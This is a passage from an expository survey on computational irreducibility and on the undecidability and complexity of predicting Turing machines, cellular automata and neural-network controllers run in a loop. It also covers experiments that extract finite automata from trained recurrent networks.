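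Tabatabaei Ghomi objects more broadly that irreducibility rules out prediction only if prediction must cover all cases, extend over unlimited time, or be perfectly precise. On time, definitions such as Zwirn and Delahaye's compare how the number of operations grows as n increases, and such comparisons may be uninformative for small n. Tabatabaei Ghomi compares two programs that count bacteria which double in number every generation. One adds the new bacteria one at a time and needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations. The other needs a number of operations that grows only in proportion to n, but it needs many for each generation. The first program is faster up to about the tenth generation. As for precision, weather forecasts are never exact or certain, and meteorologists grade them on a scale instead of calling them right or wrong. An irreducible process may be predictable in this ordinary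 sense.

Approximate methods help less with the question of whether a controller will ever enter a bad state than with most questions, because it requires an exact answer over unlimited time. A forecast of a robot's position that is usually right to within a metre may be useful for planning, but it cannot rule out a brief collision that falls within its error. Approximate methods become relevant again if engineers relax the question by considering only the next thousand steps, adding a safety margin or accepting a small probability of collision.

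Coarse-graining can help without any such relaxation, as long as the coarse description keeps the feature that makes a state bad. Suppose that under Rule 146 a state is bad if three adjacent cells are on. If the starting state has no such run, no bad state will ever occur, and we can know this without predicting any rows. The coarse rule would not help if badness depended on the exact arrangement of cells within a block.

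A safety question about a computationally irreducible machine may still be answerable. A proof of safety needs to show only that every future state lacks some feature, which may be much easier than computing any of those states.

### Running every small machine

Researchers can use small Turing machines to test how common shortcuts are, because they can run every machine of a given size. In *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) ran all 2,985,984 machines with three states and two symbols on 21 inputs each, stopping every run after 1,000 steps. They then selected 1,684 machines that had halted on some inputs but not others. Using a program that looks for formulas behind sequences of numbers, they tried to predict the missing outputs, running times and amounts of tape used from the results they had.

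After some improvements, the program failed on only eight machines, or 0.47 per cent. These machines ran longest, and one took 894,481,409 steps on a single input. In a further sample of four-state machines, the program sometimes found a plausible formula that was wrong. One such formula gave a running time of 45,925 steps when the true figure was 43,739. The experiment suggests that shortcuts are common among very small machines, though the successes rest on agreement over 21 inputs. The eight failures don't establish irreducibility, since another program might find formulas for those machines.

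The Busy Beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state, two-symbol Turing machine takes when started on a tape of zeros. If S(n) is known, we can decide whether an n-state machine halts from that tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine that is still running after that will never halt. No algorithm computes S(n) for every n, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

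In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that no other five-state machine halts later took until 2024. An online collaboration finished the proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) describe the proof in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*.

A five-state table has ten entries with 21 options each, which makes about 16.7 trillion tables. The collaboration avoided most of them by filling in entries only as needed. The search starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry. It then creates a new machine for each way of filling that entry and repeats the process with each one. The search also skips duplicates that differ only in the names of their states. This left 181,385,789 machines.

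A series of programs called deciders tested whether each five-state machine halts. Those that halt do so soon enough to be simulated to the end. To prove that a machine runs forever, most deciders look for a set of configurations that includes the starting configuration but no halting one, and in which every step from a member leads to a member. The set may include many configurations that the machine never reaches.

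The deciders failed on 13 of the 181 million machines, and members of the collaboration wrote individual proofs for those. One of them, Skelet #1, starts to repeat only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, far too many to simulate one by one. The low failure rate is encouraging for programs that may answer "unknown", although the collaborators spent two years designing the deciders specifically for this set of machines.

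The result also applies only to a tape of zeros. *An Automated Approach to the Collatz Conjecture* (2021) lists it as unknown whether Marxen and Buntrock's machine halts on every input. Pascal Michel showed that the machine carries out a procedure similar to the one in the Collatz conjecture, which halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Nobody has proved the conjecture, which says that repeating this procedure eventually leads every positive whole number to 1. *Problems in number theory from busy beaver competition* (2013) reports that this kind of similarity makes halting on general inputs an open problem in number theory for some record-setting machines.

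### Antihydra

With six states, a similar difficulty arises even on a tape of zeros. A contributor known as mxdys first reported the machine called Antihydra in June 2024. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives its complete transition table:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, switch to B | write 1, go right, stay in A |
| B | write 0, go left, switch to C | write 1, go left, switch to E |
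| C | write 1, go left, switch to D | write 1, go left, stay in C |
| D | write 1, go left, switch to A | write 0, go left, switch to B |
| E | write 1, go left, switch to F | write 1, go right, stay in E |
| F | halt | write 0, go right, switch to A |

Nobody knows whether the machine ever halts.

Analysis of the machine has produced a much simpler description. The procedure starts with the number 8 and a counter at zero. If the number is even, the procedure multiplies it by 3/2 and adds 2 to the counter. If the number n is odd, the procedure replaces it with (3n − 1)/2 and subtracts 1 from the counter. The machine halts if the number is odd while the counter is at zero. The first eight numbers are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and 135, and the counter stands at 10 after the procedure has processed all eight. The numbers keep growing, so no configuration ever recurs, and the argument from repetition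 that settled the future of the robot in the corridor doesn't apply.

Predicting Antihydra with this description also takes far less computation than running it step by step. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact number of machine steps that each round of arithmetic replaces. For example, a round that starts with the counter at zero and a block of 1,000 ones on the tape replaces 756,011 steps. Even with this shortcut, Antihydra's long-run behaviour is still an open problem.

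A rough calculation suggests that it never halts. Suppose that odd and even numbers turned up like the results of a fair coin, and let q be the chance that the counter ever falls one below its present level. Half the time, the next number is odd and the counter falls at once. Otherwise it rises by 2 and must then fall by three levels, which has probability q³. So

q = ½ + ½q³

and the relevant solution is q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. If the counter stands at c, the machine halts only if the counter drops c + 1 levels, with probability q to the power c + 1. Blanchard and colleagues give an exponent of 1,073,720,885, which reflects how high the counter climbs early in the run, and a halting probability of about 4.84 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵.

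This is strong evidence only if the coin is a good model. The sequence of odd and even numbers is fixed, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad probabilistic models can predict that a machine is certain to halt when it provably runs forever. A long run without a halt can also mislead. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records a six-state machine that halts after 30,505,241,149,212 steps, so someone who watched only the first ten trillion would not have seen it halt.

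Researchers are finding more machines like Antihydra. In August 2026, 1,094 six-state machines remained unresolved. Dos Santos and colleagues built a system on Google's Gemini models that records a machine's run, conjectures compact rules from the recording without analysing the transition table, and proves the rules in Lean, another proof-checking program. For eleven machines with no earlier published analysis, it proved that each halts if and only if a short arithmetic procedure reaches a certain configuration. These descriptions resemble an ideal outcome for interpretability because they are short, readable and provably exact, but whether the eleven machines halt is still unknown.

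### Langton's ant

Langton's ant moves on an endless grid of black and white squares. On a white square it turns left, and on a black square it turns right. It then changes the colour of the square and moves forward one square. From an all-white grid, its path looks disordered for about 10,000 steps. The ant then settles into a 104-step pattern that repeats indefinitely and carries it away in a straight line.

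In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn calls this an observation that nobody can yet prove, but a simulation can prove it for the all-white start. Once the ant has completed a cycle and faces the same arrangement of squares further along, with only untouched white squares beyond, it must repeat that cycle forever. The unsolved problem is whether the ant ends up in this pattern from every start with finitely many black squares.

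The weaker claim that the ant never stays within a bounded region does have a proof that covers every start. Suppose the ant did stay within one. It would then visit some squares infinitely often and eventually visit no others. Take the highest row of these squares, and the rightmost square in that row. The ant turns at every step, so its horizontal and vertical moves alternate, which means it enters any given square either always horizontally or always vertically. It can enter the chosen square only from the left or from below, because it no longer visits the squares above and to the right. Each visit changes the square's colour, so the ant turns in opposite directions on successive visits. If it enters from the left, every second visit sends it upwards, and if it enters from below, every second visit sends it to the right. In both cases it reaches a square it was supposed to have stopped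 visiting, which is a contradiction. The proof uses only the ant's rule and does not require calculating the ant's position at any particular step.

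## Undecidability and cost of prediction for neural networks run in a loop

A recurrent network with fixed weights has a fixed number of hidden values, but if these are exact numbers, a single one can store any amount of data in its digits, much as a Turing machine can on its endless tape. Some networks of this kind can simulate any computer, which makes questions about their long-run behaviour undecidable. Networks on real hardware round their numbers, so these questions become decidable if the environment is also finite, though answering them may take far too long.

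### Storing a tape in a number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) proved in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine. Each unit in their networks adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function σ to the total. This function returns 0 for negative numbers, 1 for numbers above 1, and the number itself in between.

The construction splits the tape at the head into two stacks, each with the symbol nearest the head on top. If the tape symbols are 0 and 1, one number q between 0 and 1 can hold a whole stack. Written in base 4, q has a digit 1 for each symbol 0 and a digit 3 for each symbol 1, starting from the top. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. Simple arithmetic then does the work of the head:

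- **Reading the top symbol.** σ(4q − 2) is 1 if the top symbol is 1, and 0 if it is 0. For q = 55/64, 4q − 2 is about 1.44, so the result is 1.
- **Removing the top symbol.** The new value is 4q − 3 if the symbol was 1, and 4q − 1 if it was 0. Here 4q − 3 is 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4, which represents the stack 0, 1.
- **Adding a symbol.** q/4 + 3/4 puts a 1 on top, and q/4 + 1/4 puts a 0 on top.

The digits 0 and 2 never occur, which leaves a gap between stacks with a 0 on top and stacks with a 1 on top. Without the gap, a continuous function such as σ could not separate the two cases. Each stored symbol takes two binary digits of q, so a stack of 1,000 symbols needs 2,000 bits of precision.

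A network's computational power depends on the choice of σ. *Computational Power of Interactive Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) recounts that networks whose units output only 0 or 1 are equivalent to finite-state automata, and that Siegelmann and Sontag raised their power to that of Turing machines by changing the function. Hyötyniemi (1996), in *Turing Machines are Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave another construction, in which all units are identical and apply a "cut" function, now called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Carmantini, beim Graben and colleagues (2015), in *Turing Computation with Recurrent Artificial Neural Networks*, found a more efficient way to turn a Turing machine into a recurrent network.

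### A counter machine in a control loop

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, adapted this kind of result to a controller that acts on an environment. Their controller is a feedforward network, which has no hidden state. Their proof uses two-counter machines, which are simpler than Turing machines. A two-counter machine has a numbered list of instructions and two counters, c₀ and c₁, that hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. It has four kinds of instruction:

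- INC(i) adds 1 to counter i and goes to the next line.
- DEC(i) subtracts 1 from counter i, unless it is already 0, and goes to the next line.
- JZ(i, m) jumps to line m if counter i is 0, and otherwise goes to the next line.
- STOP, on the last line, ends the run.

The machine starts on line 0 with both counters at 0. Marvin Minsky showed in 1967 that it is undecidable whether such a machine ever stops, because two counters are enough to simulate a Turing machine. A whole number can hold a stack in its digits, so a machine with several counters can store a tape. Two counters can then replace several. For example, if three counters stand at 3, 1 and 2, the number 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600 records all of them. To add 1 to the middle counter, the two-counter machine multiplies 600 by 3. It does this by repeatedly taking 1 from its first counter and adding 3 to its second. To test whether the middle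 counter is 0, it checks whether the number is divisible by 3.

Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that carries out one step of a given two-counter machine. Its inputs are the current line p and the counters c₀ and c₁, and its outputs are their next values. The environment copies the three outputs back to the network as its next inputs.

The network first has to detect which line is current. For line ℓ, three units do this:

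u = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1)

v = ReLU(u − 1)

aₗ = ReLU(u − 2v)

If p equals ℓ, then u is 1 and v is 0, so aₗ is 1. If p is smaller than ℓ, then u, v and aₗ are all 0. If p exceeds ℓ by d, then u is d + 1 and v is d, so u − 2v is 1 − d. This is at most 0 because d is at least 1, so aₗ is 0. The detector therefore outputs 1 on line ℓ and 0 on every other line.

Each line except STOP also has its own small group of units, which Schilling and Zimmermann call a gadget. A gadget outputs the next values if its line is current and otherwise returns its inputs unchanged. The following formulas do this for instructions that use c₀, and the formulas for c₁ are analogous.

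| Instruction on line ℓ | New c₀ | New p |
|---|---|---|
| INC(0) | c₀ + aₗ | p + aₗ |
| DEC(0) | ReLU(c₀ − aₗ) | p + aₗ |
| JZ(0, m) | c₀ | p + aₗ + (m − ℓ − 1)z, where z = ReLU(aₗ − c₀) |

In the jump gadget, z is 1 if the current line is ℓ and c₀ is 0, and 0 otherwise. When z is 1, the new line is ℓ + 1 + (m − ℓ − 1) = m. When the current line is ℓ but c₀ is not 0, the new line is ℓ + 1.

All gadgets run in parallel, and the network adds up their outputs. A program with k lines, including STOP, has k − 1 gadgets. On any line other than STOP, one gadget produces the new values and the other k − 2 return the old ones, so the network subtracts the old values k − 2 times to leave the new values. On the STOP line, no gadget is active, so all k − 1 return the old values. The same subtraction then leaves one copy of the old values, and the state never changes again.

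The machine stops if and only if the closed loop, started at (0, 0, 0), reaches a state in which p is the number of the STOP line. An algorithm that decides reachability for such loops would therefore solve the halting problem for two-counter machines, which is impossible.

### A worked example

Consider a program with four lines:

| Line | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | INC(0) |
| 1 | DEC(1) |
| 2 | JZ(1, 0) |
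| 3 | STOP |

Here k is 4, so the network has three gadgets and subtracts the old values twice. The sum for c₀ is (c₀ + a₀) + c₀ + c₀ − 2c₀, or c₀ + a₀. Simplifying the other two outputs in the same way gives the network's complete update rule:

new c₀ = c₀ + a₀

new c₁ = ReLU(c₁ − a₁)

new p = p + a₀ + a₁ + a₂ − 3 ReLU(a₂ − c₁)

The factor −3 is m − ℓ − 1 for a jump from line 2 to line 0. The first steps of the run are:

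| Step | p | c₀ | c₁ | Detector that equals 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a₀ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | a₁ |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | a₂ |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | a₀ |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | a₁ |

At step 2, ReLU(a₂ − c₁) is 1, so the new p is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 and the program returns to its first line. Every three steps, c₀ grows by 1 while c₁ stays at 0. No state ever recurs, so waiting for a repetition would not settle whether the loop reaches line 3. But it can be proved by induction that p is never 3. At the start, p is 0, 1 or 2 and c₁ is 0, and if this is true at one step, it is also true at the next.

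Changing line 1 to INC(1) changes the network's formula for the new c₁ to c₁ + a₁ and leaves everything else the same. With p written first, the run is now (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (2, 1, 1), (3, 1, 1), so the loop reaches the STOP line at step 3.

Both answers are easy to find because the programs are so short. A two-counter machine can also simulate Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine, and nobody knows whether Antihydra halts. The same construction therefore gives a network whose weights anyone could write down, but it is also unknown whether the loop ever reaches its target.

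### How simple the network can be

Schilling and Zimmermann conclude that reachability is undecidable even for networks with integer weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. This holds even with a single starting state and a target that only requires one output to equal a particular whole number. Only the width of the layers grows with the length of the program the network simulates.

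They also prove a version for a network with a single hidden layer. This layer contains the six hidden layers of the original network side by side, and the results pass from one to the next through the environment, so seven rounds of the loop compute what the original network computes in one. Extra inputs and outputs pass a 1 around a ring of seven positions so that only every seventh round counts towards reaching the target. This network needs more than three inputs and outputs, and their number depends on the program.

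In these results, the start is fixed and the network varies. A universal two-counter machine, like a universal Turing machine, lets us fix the network and vary the start instead. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of starting counter values, whether the resulting network's loop reaches the target.

Replacing the network with a more readable rule does not remove the difficulty. Schilling and other colleagues had already encoded two-counter machines in loops controlled by a decision tree whose conditions only compare one variable with a constant. An engineer who extracts an exact tree from a network can therefore still face an undecidable question. Schilling and Zimmermann note that some environments make the question undecidable even without a controller, so their contribution is to show that a trivial environment does not make it decidable.

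These weights were deliberately constructed rather than trained, so the theorem provides no evidence of how often questions about trained controllers are this hard.

### Confirming that a target is reachable

If a loop reaches its target from a single known start, running it will eventually show this. But safety questions usually concern infinitely many starts, such as every position within a metre of the origin, and nobody can run the loop from each one.

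For ReLU networks, a program can process all these starting states together. Suppose they form a polyhedron, a region defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Each ReLU unit outputs either its input or zero, so the network maps the polyhedron to a finite union of polyhedra. If the environment also maps polyhedra to finite unions of polyhedra, the program can compute the set of possible states after each step and check whether it overlaps the target.

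Schilling and Zimmermann extend this to a broader class of environments by representing numbers as infinite strings of binary digits. One third is 0.010101… in this form. A finite automaton can read several such strings side by side and check a relation between them. It can check that one number is the sum of two others, for instance, by keeping track of only the carry. Sälzer and colleagues had already shown that an automaton of this kind can check whether a given ReLU network maps one list of numbers to another.

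If a second automaton describes the environment, combining it with the first produces an automaton for one full round of the loop, and chaining k copies of that automaton produces one for k rounds. Adding the start and target conditions gives an automaton that accepts some string exactly when a run reaches the target after k rounds. Whether an automaton accepts any string is decidable, so a program can check k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

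This makes reachability semi-decidable for such environments. The method covers environments that switch between several linear rules, and Schilling and Zimmermann mention adaptive cruise control as an application. It also covers the environment that copies its input, for which reachability is undecidable, so no general method can decide reachability for this class.

### Bounded and unbounded properties

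Hosseini and colleagues found that bounded properties are decidable, but unbounded ones are not in general. This result applies when linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" can describe the agents, the environment and the starting states. Recurrent networks with ReLU units can be described this way.

The proof for bounded properties starts by writing out the loop one step at a time. At each step, either a ReLU unit's input is negative and its output is 0, or its output equals its input. Once one of these cases is chosen for every unit at every step, only linear inequalities remain, and standard methods can determine whether they have a solution. The number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the number of combinations of choices can grow exponentially. For 32 ReLU units over 10 steps, there are 320 choices and up to 2³²⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁶) combinations, though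 good solvers avoid trying most of them.

Even a single pass through a network can be expensive to analyse when the input may vary. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, presents a proof that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as a large class of puzzles for which nobody knows a generally fast method. The proof starts from logical formulas such as "(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C)" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

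1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C)

is 1 when at least one of A, B and C is true, and 0 when none is. For "not A", the formula uses 1 − A. A network can add up the results for all clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the formula is true. Further units compute ReLU(A − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − A) − 0.5, which is 0 only if A is exactly 0 or 1. Asking whether any input produces the right total, with zeros from all these further units, is then the same as asking whether the formula can be true.

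In their proof for unbounded properties, Hosseini and colleagues use the universality of recurrent networks. As in Schilling and Zimmermann's proof, the environment returns each action as the next observation. No algorithm can decide for every such network whether the first component of its action will eventually exceed a given constant between 0 and 1.

They also point out an error in an earlier undecidability proof for agents without memory. The proof relies on building a step function out of ReLU units, which is impossible because a step function jumps from one value to another and any finite combination of continuous functions is continuous. Schilling and Zimmermann's line detector avoids the problem because it only has to be right for whole numbers. Its output rises gradually from 0 to 1 as its input goes from ℓ − 1 to ℓ, but the loop never produces an input strictly between the two.

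### Bounded values with unlimited precision

Keeping hidden values within a fixed range does not make long-run questions decidable. The counters in these constructions can grow without limit, but in Siegelmann and Sontag's networks every value lies between 0 and 1, and the digits of those values store the memory.

In another of Bollig's examples, the network receives a sequence of letters from outside, and the question is whether any sequence makes its output reach one half. This resembles asking whether a controller is safe whatever observations it receives. The proof uses probabilistic automata, which move between finitely many states with probabilities that depend on the letter. Each hidden unit stores the probability that the automaton is in a particular state, so the hidden values again lie between 0 and 1. The question is undecidable for probabilistic automata, and therefore for recurrent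 networks too.

Undecidability in these examples depends on unlimited precision, because the probabilities may need more digits with every letter. Clipping every hidden value to a safe range does not limit the network's memory unless the number of digits is also limited.

### Finite precision

The main reply to these theorems is that real networks always have limited precision. A network with 32 hidden units of 16 bits each has at most 2⁵¹² memory states, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴, so it is a finite-state controller, though nobody could write out its transition table. Conversely, a simple recurrent network can simulate any finite automaton, a result that the lecture notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) credit to Minsky.

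If the environment is also finite and the loop is deterministic, a joint state must eventually repeat. Running the loop for as many steps as there are joint states therefore shows whether it ever reaches a collision.

Rounding can make the loop in the worked example repeat, although it never repeats in exact arithmetic. Suppose a computer stores p, c₀ and c₁ in the common 16-bit floating-point format and rounds once at the end of each step. This format cannot represent every whole number above 2,048, and 2,049 rounds to 2,048. The loop is at (0, 2048, 0) after 6,144 steps. The next INC(0) leaves c₀ unchanged, and the loop returns to the same state at step 6,147.

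Neither loop reaches the STOP line in this example, but a program that had to count to 3,000 before stopping would stop only in the exact version. A proof about a network with exact numbers therefore doesn't automatically apply to the same network on a computer, or vice versa.

Finite precision removes undecidability, but running 2⁵¹² steps would take more than 10¹³⁵ seconds at 10¹⁸ steps a second. The bound alone does not show that prediction is hard, because a shortcut may exist. For example, a rule that adds 1 to a 512-bit number, returning to 0 after the largest, also takes 2⁵¹² steps to repeat, yet its state after n steps is easy to calculate. This example does not settle whether some shortcut works for every rule.

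### Reachability from a compact description

Reachability is easy to decide given a list of every joint state and its successor. A computer can follow the list from the start state, and the work is at most proportional to the list's length. The difficulty arises because the usual description is much shorter than the list. In the simple recurrent network with 32 hidden units, the 1,024 weights between those units fit in 2 kilobytes at 16 bits each, while a list of the memory states would have 2⁵¹² entries.

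For rules with such a compact description, reachability is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, with no limit on running time. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in this class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it with little computation.

Reachability belongs to PSPACE because a simulation needs to store only the current joint state and a count of the steps so far. For a loop with 512 bits of joint state, the count also fits in about 512 bits. The simulation stops when it reaches the target or when the count equals the number of joint states. It uses little memory but may take a very long time.

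Every other PSPACE problem translates into reachability because a network run in a loop can simulate a Turing machine that solves the problem on a tape of m cells. For each cell, a few units with values 0 and 1 store its contents, whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's state. The next contents of a cell depend only on that cell and its two neighbours. ReLU units can compute this dependence, because ReLU(A + B − 1) gives "A and B" and 1 − A gives "not A". The network's size grows roughly in proportion to m, while the number of possible tapes grows exponentially. The machine accepts exactly when the loop reaches a state that contains the accepting symbol.

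A method that decides reachability quickly in every case would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, including all the NP problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The earlier Rule 110 result covered predictions over at most as many steps as the input's size, which a computer can simulate in reasonable time, whereas here the relevant number of steps can be exponential in the length of the description.

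Prediction can be hard even when the units are very simple. *PSPACE-Completeness of Majority Automata Networks* (Goles, Montealegre and colleagues, 2016) studies networks in which each cell adopts the majority value among its neighbours. When the cells update in blocks, one block after another, predicting whether a given cell will ever change is PSPACE-complete.

### Rice-like theorems for automata networks

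An automata network is a finite set of cells, each with finitely many states and its own update rule, which may depend on any of the other cells. A recurrent neural network with limited precision and constant input is one example. Because the number of configurations is finite, the undecidability in Rice's theorem cannot carry over, but a similarly general result can hold for how much computation prediction requires.

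*Rice-Like Theorems for Automata Networks* (Gamard, Guillon, Perrot and Theyssier, 2021) studies properties of a network's dynamics, the full diagram of which configuration leads to which. Its main theorem covers properties that can be expressed in first-order logic, using statements about all or some configurations and the single steps between them, such as "some configuration leads to itself". Any fixed property of this kind is either trivial, NP-hard or coNP-hard to test from the network's update rules. A property is trivial if it holds for all but finitely many possible diagrams, or fails for all but finitely many.

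A simple example shows why it can be hard to tell whether a network has a resting state, meaning a configuration that leads to itself. A network can have one cell for each variable in a logical formula, plus one extra cell. The variable cells never change. The extra cell keeps its value if the formula is true for the current values of the variables, and flips otherwise. The network then has a resting state exactly when some values of the variables make the formula true. A researcher may therefore know a network's complete rule and still have no fast general method for finding out whether it has a resting state.

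Gamard and colleagues also proved that testing becomes PSPACE-hard if the property is part of the input. For networks whose rules allow several next configurations, they proved that testing non-trivial properties of the limit set is PSPACE-hard, under a technical condition on the property. Their theorem is therefore a finite counterpart to Kari's theorem for cellular automata.

First-order logic cannot express reachability over an unlimited number of steps. *Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds* (2025) uses monadic second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets of configurations. It can express "y is reachable from x" as "every set that contains x and that no step leaves also contains y". The paper also describes progress towards theorems for networks in which all cells have the same set of states, which are closer to neural networks with identical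 units.

These theorems cover only properties that depend on the shape of the diagram, such as whether the network has a cycle of length three. Whether the network reaches a particular collision state also depends on how the configurations are labelled, and the PSPACE result for reachability covers questions of this kind.

### Environments that provide memory

The long-run behaviour of a controller with limited precision can still be undecidable if its environment stores data for it. The controller must be able to change something in the environment and later observe the change, with no fixed limit on how much it can store this way. A Turing machine's tape meets these conditions, as does the copying environment in Schilling and Zimmermann's proof, where the network has no memory and the environment holds the counters.

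Long-run behaviour can be undecidable even in an environment with nothing like a tape or a file. One example is a robot on an endless floor of square cells, with one wall along the left edge and another along the bottom. Its sensors register only whether it is touching each wall. Its distances from the left and bottom walls can serve as two counters. Moving right adds 1 to the first counter, moving left subtracts 1, and the left wall sensor shows whether the counter is 0. A finite table of controller states can hold the program, so this robot can carry out any two-counter program. No algorithm can decide, for every such table, whether the robot ever enters a given controller state.

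A corridor that is endless in one direction provides only one counter. Whether a one-counter machine stops is decidable, so the robot's question is decidable in the corridor. The second wall and the second direction make it undecidable, although the robot's memory is just as small in both cases.

Any limit on the size of the floor makes the question decidable again, and the size then determines how much computation is needed to answer it. With 20 controller states and a room of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the loop has 20 million joint states, and a computer can check them all in seconds. If the controller can instead write to a one-gigabyte file, the file alone has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible contents. The loop still has a finite number of joint states, but no computer could ever run it for that many steps.

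## Experiments that extract a recurrent controller's update rule

The theorems about neural networks rely on weights chosen for a proof. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to turn the weights that training produces into rules that people can read. How far such a rule can be trusted over many steps depends on how the researchers compared it with the network.

### From grids to queries

Much of the early work used networks that read a string of symbols and then accept or reject it. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, cut the range of each hidden unit into a few intervals, which divides the space of hidden states into boxes. Their method starts from the initial hidden state, feeds in each possible symbol and records which box the new hidden state falls into. It then continues from the first hidden state found in each new box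 until no more boxes appear. Each box found this way becomes a state of a finite automaton, and a standard procedure merges states when doing so doesn't change which strings the automaton accepts.

John Kolen had already objected to methods of this kind in *Fool's Gold* (1993), on the grounds that an extracted machine may reflect the extraction method as much as the network. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has one hidden value h, which starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards 1 at every step:

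hₜ₊₁ = 0.9hₜ + 0.1

The network raises an alarm when h exceeds 0.95, which first happens at step 29. If we split the range of h in half, the first step goes from 0 to 0.1 and stays in the lower half, so the extracted machine has a single state that leads back to itself and never raises the alarm. With 20 intervals, the machine has 11 states but gets stuck in the interval from 0.65 to 0.7 and also never raises the alarm. With 1,000 intervals, it raises the alarm at step 29.

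Omlin and Giles chose the grid by looking for a small automaton that classifies all the training strings correctly. This helps only if the training strings are long enough. In the example, if no training string reaches step 29, the one-state machine classifies them all correctly.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, build the automaton with L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton from two kinds of query. The first is whether the network accepts a particular string, which they check by running the network once. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, on which string it fails. They can't check this directly, so they compare the proposed automaton with a coarse division of the network's hidden states. When the two disagree about a string, they run the network on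 it to see which is wrong. They then either use the string in L* to correct the automaton or make the division finer.

Every correction in this procedure comes from a real run of the network, but even when the automaton and the coarse division agree, both may differ from the network. The search also found strings that networks misclassified despite perfect scores on their test data.

Controllers often receive images or long lists of measurements, so a table with one column per possible observation would be enormous. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2019), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, added layers that round both the hidden state and the observation to a few levels, which let them write out the rounded network as a table. For the video game Pong, 3 memory states and 10 distinct observations were enough for perfect play. The table describes the network with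 the rounding layers, which differs slightly from the original network.

A formula for a controller's transitions may extend to states that never came up, which a table of observed transitions does not cover. Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, look for whole-number codes in a network's hidden states, extract a finite-state machine and then search for a short formula that reproduces its transitions. Their program, which writes the result as Python code, solved 32 of 62 small algorithmic tasks.

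### When training produces a finite automaton

In the streaming parity task, a network reads zeros and ones and must output 1 if it has seen an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A two-state automaton can do this for sequences of any length by switching state at each 1. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on every sequence of up to ten symbols. The network was still correct on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols.

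To find out why, they extracted an automaton after each round of training. The hidden state that the network reaches after each training sequence becomes a state of the automaton. Two hidden states count as one if the distance between them is below a small threshold. Early in training, the automaton has few states and gives random outputs. It then grows into a tree with a separate branch for every training sequence, which amounts to memorizing them. At about the time the training error reaches zero, branches start to merge. Once every transition leads to a state that already exists, the automaton is finite, and the network's error drops at all sequence lengths at once.

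Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging with a model of two nearby hidden states. Let d₀ be the distance between them at the start of training, e₀² the average squared difference between the outputs they initially lead to, and N the number of continuations that the training data contain for both. Let r be the speed at which training moves hidden states divided by the speed at which it changes outputs. The model gives the squared distance after training as

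d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²), where A = d₀² − N r e₀²/d₀²

B measures how much the correct outputs differ over the shared continuations. If they differ at all, B and d² are both positive, so the two states stay apart. If the correct outputs always agree, B is 0 and the formula reduces to A when A is positive and to 0 otherwise. The states merge only if A is negative, which is more likely when they share more continuations.

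Small initial weights also help. If each step initially multiplies the distances between hidden states by a factor G < 1, states reached after many steps start out very close together. The condition for merging a pair of states becomes roughly C < N × Gⁿ⁻ᵐ, where m is the length of the shorter sequence leading to the pair, n is the length of the shortest continuation and C is an unknown constant that depends on the network.

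The experiments fit this account. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights, accuracy on 100-symbol sequences jumped from chance (50 per cent) to 100 per cent across a sharp boundary. All the networks on both sides of the boundary had fitted their training data, so one could not tell from the training score whether a network had memorized a tree or learned a working algorithm. Networks trained on tasks from randomly generated automata with up to seven states gave similar results.

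The final automaton had many more than two states because some equivalent states never merged. A standard minimization algorithm reduced it to the two-state automaton for parity, which shows that the extracted automaton computes parity exactly.

A short induction shows why this covers every length. All 103,460 merged pairs agreed on every possible future output, so each merger joined two sequences with the same parity. Suppose that after some long sequence the automaton is in a state created by a training sequence of the same parity. Adding the same symbol to both sequences keeps their parities equal, and the automaton moves to a state that again has the right parity. Since it starts in the right state, it is right at every length.

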